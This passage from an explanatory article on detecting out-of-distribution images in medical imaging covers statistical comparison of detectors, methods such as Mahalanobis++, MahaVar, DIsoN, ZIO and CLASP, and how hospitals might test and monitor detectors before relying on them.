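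The formula also assumes that images are independent, but those 251 crops come from five slides. If the scores of crops from the same slide had a correlation of 0.1, for example, the 251 crops would carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 4 points. Reducing that error noticeably would require more slides, because extra crops from the same five would add little information.

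### Comparing two scores on the same images

Two detectors tested on the same images tend to make some of the same mistakes. A blurred familiar slide may look suspicious to both, lowering both AUROCs without affecting the gap between them much. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples of test images, the standard error of their difference is given by

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂.

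If two detectors are tested on separate sets of 50 ID and 50 OOD images, the correlation r between their AUROC estimates is zero. Two AUROCs near 90% must then differ by about nine points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. If the detectors are tested on the same images and r is 0.8, a gap of about four points is enough. A paired test accounts for this correlation, while an unpaired test would miss some real differences.

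The bootstrap is one way to run a paired test. Researchers draw a new test set at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and calculate both AUROCs on it. They record the difference, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times, and check whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero. If several images come from one slide or patient, researchers should draw whole slides or patients instead of single images.

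A paired comparison tests every detector on the same images. *FrOoDo* (2022), a software framework for OOD detection, does this by passing each batch of images to all the detectors in turn. Its random seed fixes which images the experiment uses, so a rerun gives the same comparison, but the detectors' ranking could still change with other images.

Bootstrap intervals can also reflect variation beyond the choice of test images. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) compared 140 familiar CT scans with 140 unfamiliar ones, drawing new unfamiliar scans from its larger collections in each of 100 runs. Its intervals are also meant to reflect different splits between training and validation data, but they don't cover types of scan missing from all the collections.

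A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add this variation to a paired comparison of two medical imaging networks:

SE² = (s₁² + s₂² − 2r · s₁ · s₂)/n + δ₁² + δ₂².

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two networks' results across test images, r is the correlation between those results, and n is the number of test images. The last two terms are the variances between seeds, which aren't divided by n. If δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.01, the standard error is at least 0.014 even with unlimited test images, so a one-point gap between two single networks is weak evidence about which method is better.

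The value of 0.01 was chosen as typical of earlier studies. In those studies, the AUROC for pancreatic cancer had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between single networks and 1.2 points between ensembles. These figures are for diagnosis, so the right value for OOD detection could be higher or lower.

Sanchez and colleagues also assume that the two networks' seed effects are independent. That doesn't hold for two post-hoc detectors attached to the same network, because an unlucky run may hurt both. Researchers can instead subtract one detector's AUROC from the other's within each run and measure how much the difference varies across runs. If Mahalanobis distance led maximum softmax probability by 6, 5, 7, 6 and 6 points in five runs, its lead would be stable even if both AUROCs rose and fell by ten points. Leads of 20, −8, 15, −6 and 9 points have the same average, but a hospital that trained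 only one network couldn't rely on Mahalanobis distance being the better detector.

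## Do newer scores and large pretrained models fix the problem?

Newer scores and large pretrained models only partly fix the problem. Newer scores usually add a few points of AUROC on near-OOD images, while a suitable pretrained model can add 20 points or more. But several of the largest gains come from tests in which the unfamiliar images also came from a different laboratory or hospital. When the familiar and unfamiliar images share a source, the gains are mostly smaller, although some results on pathology slides are better.

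### Subtracting a background distance

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe two earlier repairs to Mahalanobis distance and propose another. All of them leave the trained classifier unchanged.

Ren and co-authors proposed relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 to improve near-OOD detection. The detector fits one extra Gaussian, called the background, to all the training features without using their labels. It subtracts an image's distance to the background from its distance to each class, then keeps the smallest result. A feature unrelated to the classes adds the same amount to both distances, so its contribution cancels.

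In the earlier two-feature example, the background is centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 5 along x₁ and 1 along x₂. The squared background distance is therefore x₁²/5 + x₂².

| Image | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared background distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unfamiliar (2, 6) | 36 | 36.8 | −0.8 |
| Unfamiliar (0.2, 0.5) | 3.49 | 0.26 | 3.23 |

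With a cut-off of about 2.56, which accepts 95% of familiar images, relative distance flags (0.2, 0.5), which plain Mahalanobis distance accepted. But it accepts (2, 6), which plain Mahalanobis distance flagged, and scores it as more familiar than the ordinary image.

This loss matters more for classifiers with few classes. The subtraction cancels every direction in which the class means don't differ, and the means of C classes can differ along at most C − 1 directions. An ImageNet classifier can keep up to 999 directions, while MIDOG's three-class classifier keeps only two. If a new tumour changes the features in any other direction, relative distance can't detect it. Relative distance did not solve the problem in OpenMIBOOD's histology benchmark, where every method except MDSEns averaged below 66% on near-OOD crops.

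### Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ (2025) divides each feature vector by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, to bring the features closer to the Gaussian distributions that the method assumes. Sun and colleagues used the same step for nearest-neighbour distance.

MahaVar keeps this normalization and also considers how far an image is from the other classes. If d꜀ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, the score is

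S(x) = −min d꜀ + α · Var(d꜀),

where the variance is taken over all classes and a high score marks a familiar image. Kim and Yoon observed that a familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances vary widely. An unfamiliar image is more often at a similar distance from every class.

They explain this with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class contract towards the class mean, and the means spread out until they are all equally far apart. With C classes, this arrangement needs at least C − 1 feature dimensions. A network with 768 features and 1,000 classes has too few, and there the variance term added only 0.30 points of AUROC. It added about 1.2 points in each of two networks with more features than classes.

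The next table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three networks for ImageNet and over six unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet; SSB-Hard (near) | 70.83 | 64.46 | 71.50 | 73.02 |
| ImageNet; NINCO (near) | 78.83 | 77.99 | 85.56 | 86.92 |
| ImageNet; textures (far) | 82.56 | 89.14 | 93.15 | 93.14 |
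| CIFAR-100; six datasets | 78.71 | 66.85 | 82.75 | 83.80 |
| CIFAR-10; six datasets | 89.94 | 88.12 | 90.80 | 91.12 |

Normalization accounts for most of the improvement, and the variance term adds about a point. The problem is still far from solved even on photographs, since MahaVar would accept about 76% of SSB-Hard images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

The table also shows that plain Mahalanobis distance can beat maximum softmax probability on one set of photographs and lose on another. The ranking also depends on the network. On iNaturalist, Kim and Yoon's three networks averaged 87.7% for maximum softmax probability and 84.9% for Mahalanobis distance. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a network pretrained on a larger collection of photographs and found the opposite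 order, with 96.1% for maximum softmax probability and 99.5% for Mahalanobis distance. Some of the contrast between ImageNet and medical images in OpenMIBOOD may therefore come from the choice of networks.

All methods in Kim and Yoon's comparison used the same images, but their tables show no variation between training runs. They also tuned α on unfamiliar validation images. For ImageNet, those images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test sets. With one network, raising α from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%. A hospital that chose α badly could lose more AUROC than the variance term usually adds. A version that replaces the sum with a ratio needs no α and did slightly better on that network.

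There is little evidence that either fix works on medical images. Kim and Yoon tested only on photographs. Graf and colleagues scaled feature vectors to equal length in their liver detector, but the original Mahalanobis score performed about as well.

The variance term could even make detection worse when a classifier has only two classes. In the two-feature example, the variance of the two squared distances is 16x₁², which is the square of the gap between the logits. The term therefore brings the classifier's confidence back into the score, so an unfamiliar image that makes the classifier overconfident would score as more familiar.

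### DIsoN, which trains a network for each new image

In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) train a small network to distinguish a new image from the training images and measure how hard this is. The network should learn faster when the new image has an unusual feature than when the image is ordinary.

Hospitals usually don't have the developer's training images, so DIsoN divides the work between them:

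1. The developer starts with the classifier's weights, adds a new output for the yes-or-no question, and sends the network to the hospital.
2. The hospital trains its copy on the new image alone, while the developer trains another copy on the training images.
3. The developer averages the two sets of weights, giving 80% to its own copy, and sends the result back.
4. They repeat the exchange until the shared network recognizes the new image reliably and labels at least 85% of the training images correctly.

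The score is the number of rounds, and a low score marks the image as OOD. The hospital alters the image during training, for example by cropping or flipping it, because the network could otherwise memorize it whether or not it was unusual. The best version uses only training images from the class that the classifier predicted for the new image.

On MIDOG, DIsoN averaged 69.0% over the near-OOD domains, compared with 63.2% for Mahalanobis distance. The next table splits the domains by whether the scanner or staining also changed. CIDER and PALM are competing methods that train the classifier to group features compactly.

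| Method | New tumour, changed scanner or staining | New tumour, no apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| DIsoN | 72.4 | 60.4 |
| PALM | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| CIDER | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| ViM | 66.0 | 59.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.1 | 55.6 |

DIsoN beats Mahalanobis distance by about seven points when the scanner or staining changed, but by only two when apparently neither did. PALM and CIDER both do better than DIsoN in the second group. All the methods were tested on the same 251 familiar crops, which makes the comparison fair, but Wagner and colleagues' tables don't include the variation between runs. With so few familiar slides, a two-point lead could easily be chance.

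DIsoN also detected rulers in skin photographs with an AUROC of 88.0%, pacemakers in chest X-rays with 83.9%, and annotations on breast ultrasound with 66.6%. Mahalanobis distance scored 72.7%, 55.5% and 60.8% on the same tests, but its results depend on the layer where it is measured. Anthony and Kamnitsas measured it at an early layer and got 77.1% on the ultrasound annotations, about ten points better than DIsoN. Their early-layer result for rulers, 76.9%, was still well below DIsoN's.

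Wagner and colleagues compared several weightings of the two copies on these three artefact tests, and AUROC levelled off at 80%. Their results on these tests may be slightly inflated, because they could see how each weighting performed. They didn't include MIDOG in that comparison.

Each image takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes. That could be acceptable for a single X-ray, but 1,000 crops from one slide would take at least 11 hours.

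### Following an image as noise is added

A diffusion model can detect out-of-distribution images without a classifier or labels. One approach estimates how probable the image is, but this can fail badly. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and it assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Another approach adds noise to the image, uses the model to restore it, and measures the error. This process is slow, and the model may restore the abnormal part too well.

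*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that skips the restoration. The detector adds noise to the image in five steps, and at each step the model estimates which change to the pixels would make the noisy image more probable. The detector adds up these estimates, and separately adds up how much they change from step to step. It combines the sizes of the two sums into one number and flags the image if that number is rare among familiar validation images. This takes 55 milliseconds, compared with 940 for a restoration method.

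Their near-OOD images are classes held out from the same dataset, as in *Know Your Space*. Their main model reached an AUROC of 92.1% on colorectal tissue, 89.6% on blood cells, 77.3% on skin lesions and 64.6% on kidney cells. It also scored 86.8% on pneumonia and 89.3% on Covid-19 X-rays. The high colorectal score is encouraging, but some of the tissue classes look very different from one another, like the mucus and muscle mentioned earlier.

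The diffusion model averages 83.3% over all six sets. An energy-based method trained on artificial outliers averages 79.8%, but it has results for only four of them. On those four, the diffusion model averages 80.9%, so its lead shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.1. On kidney cells it trails by almost 19 points.

The data used to train the diffusion model had a much larger effect. The table shows AUROC on two near-OOD tests after training on different collections.

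| Diffusion model trained on | Blood cells | Pneumonia X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 59.7 | 45.6 |
| Blood cells | 88.6 | 73.8 |
| Colorectal tissue | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| Several medical sets combined | 77.5 | 59.7 |

For the combined training set, Abdi and colleagues used colour images for the blood test and greyscale ones for the X-ray test. Surprisingly, training on colorectal tissue works best for pneumonia, and nobody would have known to choose it without testing. They write that they trained on kidney cells for greyscale tests, but the pneumonia result in their main comparison is identical to the one from colorectal tissue. If they chose the training set after seeing such results, the comparison favours their method. They also give no error bars, so it is unclear how much the results would change in another run.

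### The pretrained model can matter more than the score

A pathology foundation model is a large network pretrained on many tissue slides for use in many tasks. It may encode much more about the tissue than a classifier trained only to find dividing cells.

Ding and colleagues tested this on patches of lymph node tissue, treating normal tissue as familiar and tumours as unfamiliar. They compared three networks trained without labels: UNI and Pathology-SSL, trained on tissue slides, and DINO, trained on photographs. For each network they tried three scores, including one from a diffusion model that estimates how probable an image's features are. Background and colour cause trouble when such a model is applied to pixels, but they affect it much less when it is applied to features. The table gives AUROC in percent.

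| Score | UNI | Pathology-SSL | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 88.36 | 85.28 | 60.77 |
| Residual | 89.05 | 75.78 | 61.14 |
| Probability of the features | 89.38 | 81.49 | 61.29 |

Replacing DINO with UNI adds about 28 points, while using a different score with UNI's features adds at most one. The choice of score matters more with Pathology-SSL. The familiar and unfamiliar patches come from the same collection, so a change of laboratory probably doesn't explain UNI's advantage.

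But tumour and normal tissue usually differ more than two types of tumour do. UNI's pretraining data probably also included many tumours. Tumours were missing only from the data used to fit the detector, so this test can't show how UNI would represent a disease missing from its pretraining data.

However, according to Kahya and colleagues, Pocevičiūtė and co-authors found in 2025 that existing detectors for pathology don't generalize well to slides from outside cohorts.

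### One example slide and the name of the disease

Kahya and colleagues' own method, ZIO, uses foundation models that represent slides and text as vectors in the same space. For each familiar class, it averages the vectors of phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma". It then averages the resulting text vector with the vector of one example slide to get the class prototype. A new slide counts as OOD if its vector isn't similar enough to any prototype. None of these steps involves further training.

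They repeated each test with 30 random choices of example slides. In a version that uses only the example slide, this choice caused the 7.52-point spread on uterine cancer mentioned earlier. Adding text reduced the spread to 2.98 points and raised the average AUROC from 90.20% to 93.65%.

Text alone can also fail. When the familiar slides had antibody stains and the unfamiliar ones had the routine stain, a text-only version scored 14.73% on one collection of brain tumours. Adding one example slide raised the score to 99.61%, presumably because the slide contained information about the stain that the text lacked.

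With ordinary lung cancers as the familiar classes, ZIO scored 96.57% on pancreatic cancer, against 91.08% for Mahalanobis distance and 80.89% for maximum softmax probability. Its average was higher than that of all 40 rival methods, including relative Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Kahya and colleagues trained an extra network on top of the foundation model's vectors and applied the rival methods to that network. They didn't test whether a simple Mahalanobis distance on the original vectors would have done as well.

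Comparing tumours from different sources tests more directly whether ZIO is detecting the source of the slides. The lung slides came from a consortium called CPTAC, and the unfamiliar tumours came from CPTAC and two other sources, TCGA and PLCO. If ZIO were detecting the source, the TCGA and PLCO tumours should be easier to detect than the CPTAC ones. The table gives AUROC for one model that represents a whole slide as a single vector and another that represents each patch separately.

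| Unfamiliar tumour and model | CPTAC (same source) | TCGA | PLCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, whole slide | 95.12 | 95.49 | 95.65 |
| Colon, whole slide | 98.65 | 96.66 | 98.79 |
| Breast, patches | 86.59 | 90.05 | 96.42 |
| Colon, patches | 81.15 | 91.69 | 96.31 |

The whole-slide model does about as well on tumours from the same consortium, which is good evidence that it detects more than a change of source. The patch model does much worse on them, so differences in preparation or scanning may explain part of its success elsewhere. Pancreatic cancer is an exception, because the patch model scored 96.49% on CPTAC slides and 88.78% on TCGA slides.

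For rare lung cancers, the nearest shift in the lung tests, ZIO scored 87.04% and Mahalanobis distance scored 79.68%. However, the rare cancers came from PLCO and the familiar ones from TCGA, so the data source changed along with the disease.

A test on brain tumours avoids that problem because all the slides came from one cohort. The test treated seven rare tumour types as familiar and 118 other types as unfamiliar. ZIO's AUROC was 92.55% with whole-slide vectors and 74.93% with patches. Kahya and colleagues suggest that patches may lack the wider tissue context needed to tell such tumours apart. Even with whole-slide vectors, ZIO accepted 28% of the unfamiliar slides at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Kahya and colleagues compared ZIO only with its text-only and image-only versions, because many other methods need more training slides than these rare tumours provide. The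 result is therefore strong evidence that near-OOD detection can work, but it doesn't show that ZIO is the best method.

### CLASP on histology, chest X-rays and brain scans

*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) returns to Mahalanobis distance but measures it on features from medical models that match images with text. It compares an image with several text descriptions at several layers and keeps every similarity, because keeping only the highest, as a confidence score does, would discard the pattern among them. It adds 32 numbers that summarize the image's visual features, then measures the image's Mahalanobis distance from all the familiar images, treated as one group.

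The method selects layers that add information about familiar images, so it needs no OOD examples. For MIDOG, it selected layers 3, 8 and 12. With ten text descriptions, these three layers give 30 similarities. Together with 32 visual features, that makes 62 numbers per crop.

The table gives near-OOD AUROC on MIDOG with two pretrained models.

| Score | UniMedCLIP | BioMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from text similarity | 47.25 | 40.08 |
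| Mahalanobis distance on visual features | 80.48 | 72.97 |
| CLASP | 87.54 | 70.63 |

Both Mahalanobis results are well above the 63% that the same kind of score reached with OpenMIBOOD's own classifier. CLASP scores seven points higher with UniMedCLIP but two points lower with BioMedCLIP. Comparing CLASP directly with DIsoN's 69.0% would be misleading because Islam and colleagues tested 513 familiar crops instead of 251.

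They repeated the fitting ten times with about 80% of the familiar images. With UniMedCLIP, AUROC averaged 86.74%, with a standard deviation of 0.64 points. The pretrained network stayed the same throughout, so the standard deviation doesn't include variation from retraining it. The 17-point difference between UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP suggests that this variation could be large.

The average of 87.54% also combines all seven tumour domains, five of which have a changed scanner or stain. Islam and colleagues don't list the domains separately, so we can't tell how well CLASP detects a new tumour on the old scanner. The choice of layers gives some reason for caution. AUROC was 78.70% with only the last two layers, and adding earlier layers raised it by about nine points. On new chest diseases, replacing layer 11 with layer 4 raised it by only two points. Early layers also made MDSEns very sensitive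 to scanners and stains.

The chest X-ray test separates the two kinds of shift more clearly. The familiar images were normal X-rays and X-rays with pneumonia. The unfamiliar images were X-rays with other findings, X-rays of children, and ordinary photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | CLASP with UniMedCLIP | CLASP with BioMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Other chest findings | 65.40 | 56.75 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 99.89 | 97.29 |
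| Ordinary photographs | 100.00 | 100.00 |

CLASP detects children's X-rays almost perfectly, but with BioMedCLIP it does little better than chance on new findings. A hospital using UniMedCLIP would have to flag about 88% of its familiar X-rays to catch 95% of the new findings.

On brain scans, CLASP scored 99.97% at separating healthy people from patients with glioma. However, all the healthy scans came from one dataset and all the tumour scans from another, so a fairer test would use healthy and tumour scans from the same hospital. Mahalanobis distance on UniMedCLIP's visual features scored only 51.60%, but the two results may not use the same scans, because the false positive rates for the rival methods are all multiples of 2.5%, which is impossible with the 181 healthy or 1,125 tumour scans that Islam and colleagues describe.

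### How could knowing the hospital hide a new disease?

If a pretrained model's features encode the stain, scanner or hospital as well as the disease, a detector can spot a change of source very well but a new disease poorly. Suppose the detector measures Mahalanobis distance over 32 independent features, each with a variance of 1. A new scanner shifts one feature by ten standard deviations, which raises the average squared distance from 32 to 132. The squared distance for familiar images rarely exceeds 50, so the AUROC for detecting the new scanner is close to 100%.

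A new tumour from the old scanner shifts a different feature by three standard deviations. The average squared distance rises only from 32 to 41, and AUROC is about 76%. Using that feature alone would raise AUROC to about 97%, because ordinary variation in the other 31 features would no longer obscure the shift.

CLASP's chest X-ray results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Children differ from adults in anatomy as well as in where and how staff take their X-rays. The new findings may also be hard to detect because the pretrained models represent them poorly, in which case removing information about the hospital wouldn't help.

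Adding familiar images from more scanners would reduce alarms about new equipment but would not make the new tumour easier to detect. The scanner feature would vary more among familiar images, so Mahalanobis distance would give a scanner change less weight. But Mahalanobis distance rescales every feature to the same variance, so the scanner feature would still add as much ordinary variation to the distance as before.

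## How should a detector be tested before anyone relies on it?

A hospital or mapping agency should test a detector on the changes it expects to meet, using scanners, sites, regions or classes absent from the detector's training and tuning data. It should count false alarms and misses at the threshold it plans to use, and keep monitoring the scores after installation. A detector with a good average on public benchmarks may still fail on the one change that matters locally, or flag so many ordinary images that staff learn to ignore it.

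### Which changes should the test include?

*Distributional Drift Detection in Medical Imaging with Sketching and Fine-Tuned Transformer* (2024) attributes drift in medical images to new imaging technology, differences between machines and changes in the patient population. A hospital can turn these causes into specific tests. If it plans to buy a new scanner, it needs slides scanned on that machine. If it is mainly worried about rare tumours, it needs slides of them from its own laboratory and current scanner. A mapping agency might need images from another season, a neighbouring country, or a land-cover class missing from its map, such as solar farms.

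Where possible, each test should change only one thing. A set of new tumours from a new scanner can't show whether the detector responded to the tumour or the scanner, which is why the histology average for MDSEns was misleading. The hospital should also decide beforehand whether a flag on a familiar tumour from the new scanner counts as correct or as a false alarm, so that it can't choose whichever answer makes the detector look better.

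### Why hold out whole scanners, sites and regions?

If developers split images at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test set, because crops from one slide share its stain and neighbouring satellite tiles may show two halves of the same field. The detector rates these near-copies as more similar to its training data than it would rate images from a new patient or place, so AUROC comes out too high. The brain collection OASIS-3, for example, has 2,842 scans from 1,378 people, so a random split could put scans of the same brain in both the training and test sets.

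In their brain benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues kept the scans from one of eight machines out of training, and ViM separated these scans from familiar ones with an AUROC of 97.63%. But that machine also stored its images in a different orientation, which they had to correct, so it may have been unusual in other ways. Holding out each of the eight machines in turn would show whether the result is typical.

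The surgical benchmark leaves out two videos from other hospitals to avoid an unintended covariate shift. This makes the comparison between instruments cleaner, but a second hospital would want to know how the detectors perform on those videos.

### Why keep tuning images apart from test images?

A detector should be tested on different kinds of anomaly from those used to tune it, not just on different images. Cao and colleagues call it "overly optimistic" to tune on one part of an OOD dataset and test on another, so they tuned on one unseen chest disease and tested on the others.

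Zhang and colleagues follow a similar rule for photographs and never test on the OOD classes they used for tuning. They report that in the first version of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), some detectors were trained on OOD images from classes that were also in the test. Those detectors had already seen labeled examples of the classes they were supposed to flag as unfamiliar, so the task became ordinary classification.

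OpenMIBOOD doesn't meet this standard, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets they tested on. For histology, a stricter version would be to tune on six of the seven near-OOD domains, test on the seventh, and repeat this for each domain. Choosing the layer, score or pretrained model after seeing results also counts as tuning.

Developers should repeat the whole procedure over several training runs, because the detector that performs best in one run may not in the next. The hospital should then test the exact network it will install, because that network may perform worse than the average across runs.

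### Why report the worst shift beside the average?

A detector can perform well on average across shifts and still fail on one of them. In the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, a public competition on brain MRI and abdominal CT scans, performance differed greatly between types of anomaly. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude from its results that no current method is robust enough for immediate clinical use.

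Their own results show the same problem. The table gives the average AUROC over each benchmark's near-OOD datasets, followed by the lowest AUROC on any one of them.

| Score | Histology | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 91.84 / 71.50 | 97.11 / 94.81 | 99.46 / 98.47 |
| ViM | 62.67 / 50.65 | 81.14 / 68.44 | 98.40 / 97.01 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.21 / 52.45 | 76.48 / 58.27 | 96.15 / 93.80 |
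| Maximum softmax probability | 55.90 / 51.80 | 50.16 / 34.61 | 53.50 / 47.94 |

On brain scans, ViM's average performance is fairly representative of all three datasets. On surgical frames, the average overstates performance on new instruments in the same operation by 13 points. The lowest of several results is partly due to chance, so a report should give the result for every shift with its own error bar, rather than only the average or the lowest.

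The average depends on how testers weight the shifts. *In or Out?* gives every unfamiliar class equal weight, however many images it has. Pooling all the crops in MIDOG would instead give domain 3, which has 16,059 crops, more than 16 times as much influence as domain 6b, which has 974.

### How many of the flags would be right?

Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. In OpenMIBOOD, the average near-OOD FPR@95 is 91.71% for maximum softmax probability and 48.79% for ViM. The number of useful flags the hospital would get depends on how FPR@95 is defined.

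As explained earlier, OpenMIBOOD's values appear to give the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On that reading, both detectors catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar images, and the table shows how many familiar images each wrongly flags. If OpenMIBOOD instead followed the definition in *OpenOOD*, which treated ID images as positive, ViM would catch 51 of the 100 unfamiliar images and wrongly flag 495 familiar ones, so about 9% of its flags would be right.

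| Detector and test | Familiar images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, average | 9,079 | 1.0% |
| ViM, average | 4,830 | 1.9% |
| ViM, histology | 8,311 | 1.1% |
| ViM, surgery | 5,449 | 1.7% |
| ViM, brain scans | 730 | 11.5% |

A flag from maximum softmax probability would give the hospital almost no information, because it would be right about as often as flagging images at random, which is 1% of the time. ViM's average combines three unrelated medical tasks and doesn't represent any of them well. With ViM, a pathology laboratory would get about 8,300 false alarms, while a brain clinic would get about 730.

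No hospital would accept thousands of false alarms, so it would probably choose a threshold that flags only 5% of familiar images, or 495. The number of unfamiliar images caught at that threshold can be estimated from the AUROC, written as a fraction A. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the share caught is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(A) − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For histology, this gives about 12 of the 100 unfamiliar images with ViM and 8 with maximum softmax probability. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a hospital should count the catches directly. If its system runs two filters in a row, it should count the flags from both.

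Some published figures look much better because the test sets contain mostly unfamiliar images. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes, across all thresholds, the share of flags that are correct. On MIDOG's near-OOD crops, maximum softmax probability has an average AUPR of 93.66% when OOD images count as positive, but guessing would score about 93% because most of these test sets have far more unfamiliar crops than familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge this effect and note that familiar images are more common in clinics. Where 1% of images are unfamiliar, guessing would score 1%.

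### Why can a threshold fail at another site?

A threshold set at one hospital can be much too strict or too lenient at the next, even if the detector ranks images equally well at both. Suppose that at the first hospital, familiar images have an average score of 0, images of a new tumour have an average of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital sets the threshold at 1.645 to accept 95% of familiar images. A second hospital uses the same threshold, but its stain raises or lowers every score by 1.

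| Scores at the second hospital | Familiar images flagged | New tumours caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 64% | 92% |
| Raised by 1 | 26% | 91% | 92% |
| Lowered by 1 | 0.4% | 26% | 92% |

AUROC stays the same because it compares images within one hospital. In the last row, staff would see few false alarms and might think the detector was working well, although it would miss about three quarters of the new tumours.

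A change of scanner can raise scores. In the results of Gutbrod and colleagues, an MDSEns threshold that accepts 96% of crops from the training scanner flags 95% of the crops in domain 1b, which show the same tumour type on another scanner. A hospital using the second scanner would have to reject or review almost everything. Scores can also fall. Maximum softmax probability usually scored smoky surgical frames as more familiar than clear ones.

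A detector with a perfect AUROC can still fail if its scores drift. One that gives every familiar image 0.50 and every unfamiliar image 0.51 has an AUROC of 100%, but a drift of 0.02 would make its threshold useless. *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* criticizes standard evaluation for giving too little weight to the threshold. It proposes the area under the threshold curve, which penalizes poor separation between familiar and unfamiliar images.

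Each site can instead set a threshold from its own recent images, after someone has checked that they show familiar conditions. This takes many images, because even with 251 independent ones, a threshold meant to flag 5% of later images could easily flag anywhere from 2% to 8%. Class-specific thresholds, like those in the mouse liver study, need enough images of every class.

Resetting the threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't make the classifier more accurate. The tumour classifier that Koh and colleagues tested was right only 70% of the time at one new hospital. Resetting the threshold there would make the detector accept 95% of the images, including many that the classifier labels wrongly, so the hospital should measure accuracy on labeled local images first.

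### Can a weak detector still notice a shift in a whole batch?

Yes, if the shift affects most of the batch. A new scanner changes every slide, and a new region can change every satellite tile, so the small differences in score add up. A hospital could compare this week's scores with those of a fixed set of familiar images by calculating the AUROC between the two groups. If nothing has changed, the AUROC should be close to 50%, with a standard error of

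SE = √((n + m + 1) / (12nm)),

where n and m are the numbers of images in the two groups. With 500 independent images in each, the standard error is 1.8 points, so chance would rarely move the AUROC outside the range from 46.4% to 53.6%.

In OpenMIBOOD's histology tests, the average near-OOD AUROC is 62.67% for ViM and 55.90% for maximum softmax probability. Both are clearly outside that range, although neither score is much use for judging a single crop. An AUROC equal to ViM's average would be at the edge of the chance range with about 40 images in each group, and one equal to the average for maximum softmax probability would be there with about 180. At those sizes the test would detect the shift about half the time, so a hospital would want larger batches.

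A batch test can work even when the score ranks images backwards. On the pig operations in the surgical benchmark, maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 34.61%. A threshold would accept most of those frames, but comparing 100 of them with 100 familiar frames would be enough to show that the scores had changed.

However, batch monitoring is almost useless for a rare tumour. If only 1% of the new images are unfamiliar, an AUROC of 62.67% falls to 50.13% for the whole batch. Detecting that difference from chance (50%) even half the time would take about 400,000 images in each group. Only a check on each image can protect the patient with the rare tumour, so good batch results don't make up for poor near-OOD results on single images.

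Because the formula assumes independent images, a week with many slides from a single patient could trigger a false alarm. It is safer to calculate the average score for each of many ordinary weeks and set limits that those averages rarely cross. Factories use a similar technique, called statistical process control, to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies it to drift and OOD detection.

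The limits also have to allow for repeated testing. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. The familiar images used for comparison should stay fixed, because a slow drift might never trigger an alarm if the hospital kept replacing them with last month's images.

An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the cause could be a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a software update. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) treats identifying the kind of shift as a separate task. An alarm also does not necessarily mean that the classifier has become less accurate, as the survival study by Zhao and colleagues illustrates. After an alarm, the hospital should therefore have a pathologist label a random sample of the new images and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy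 before the change.
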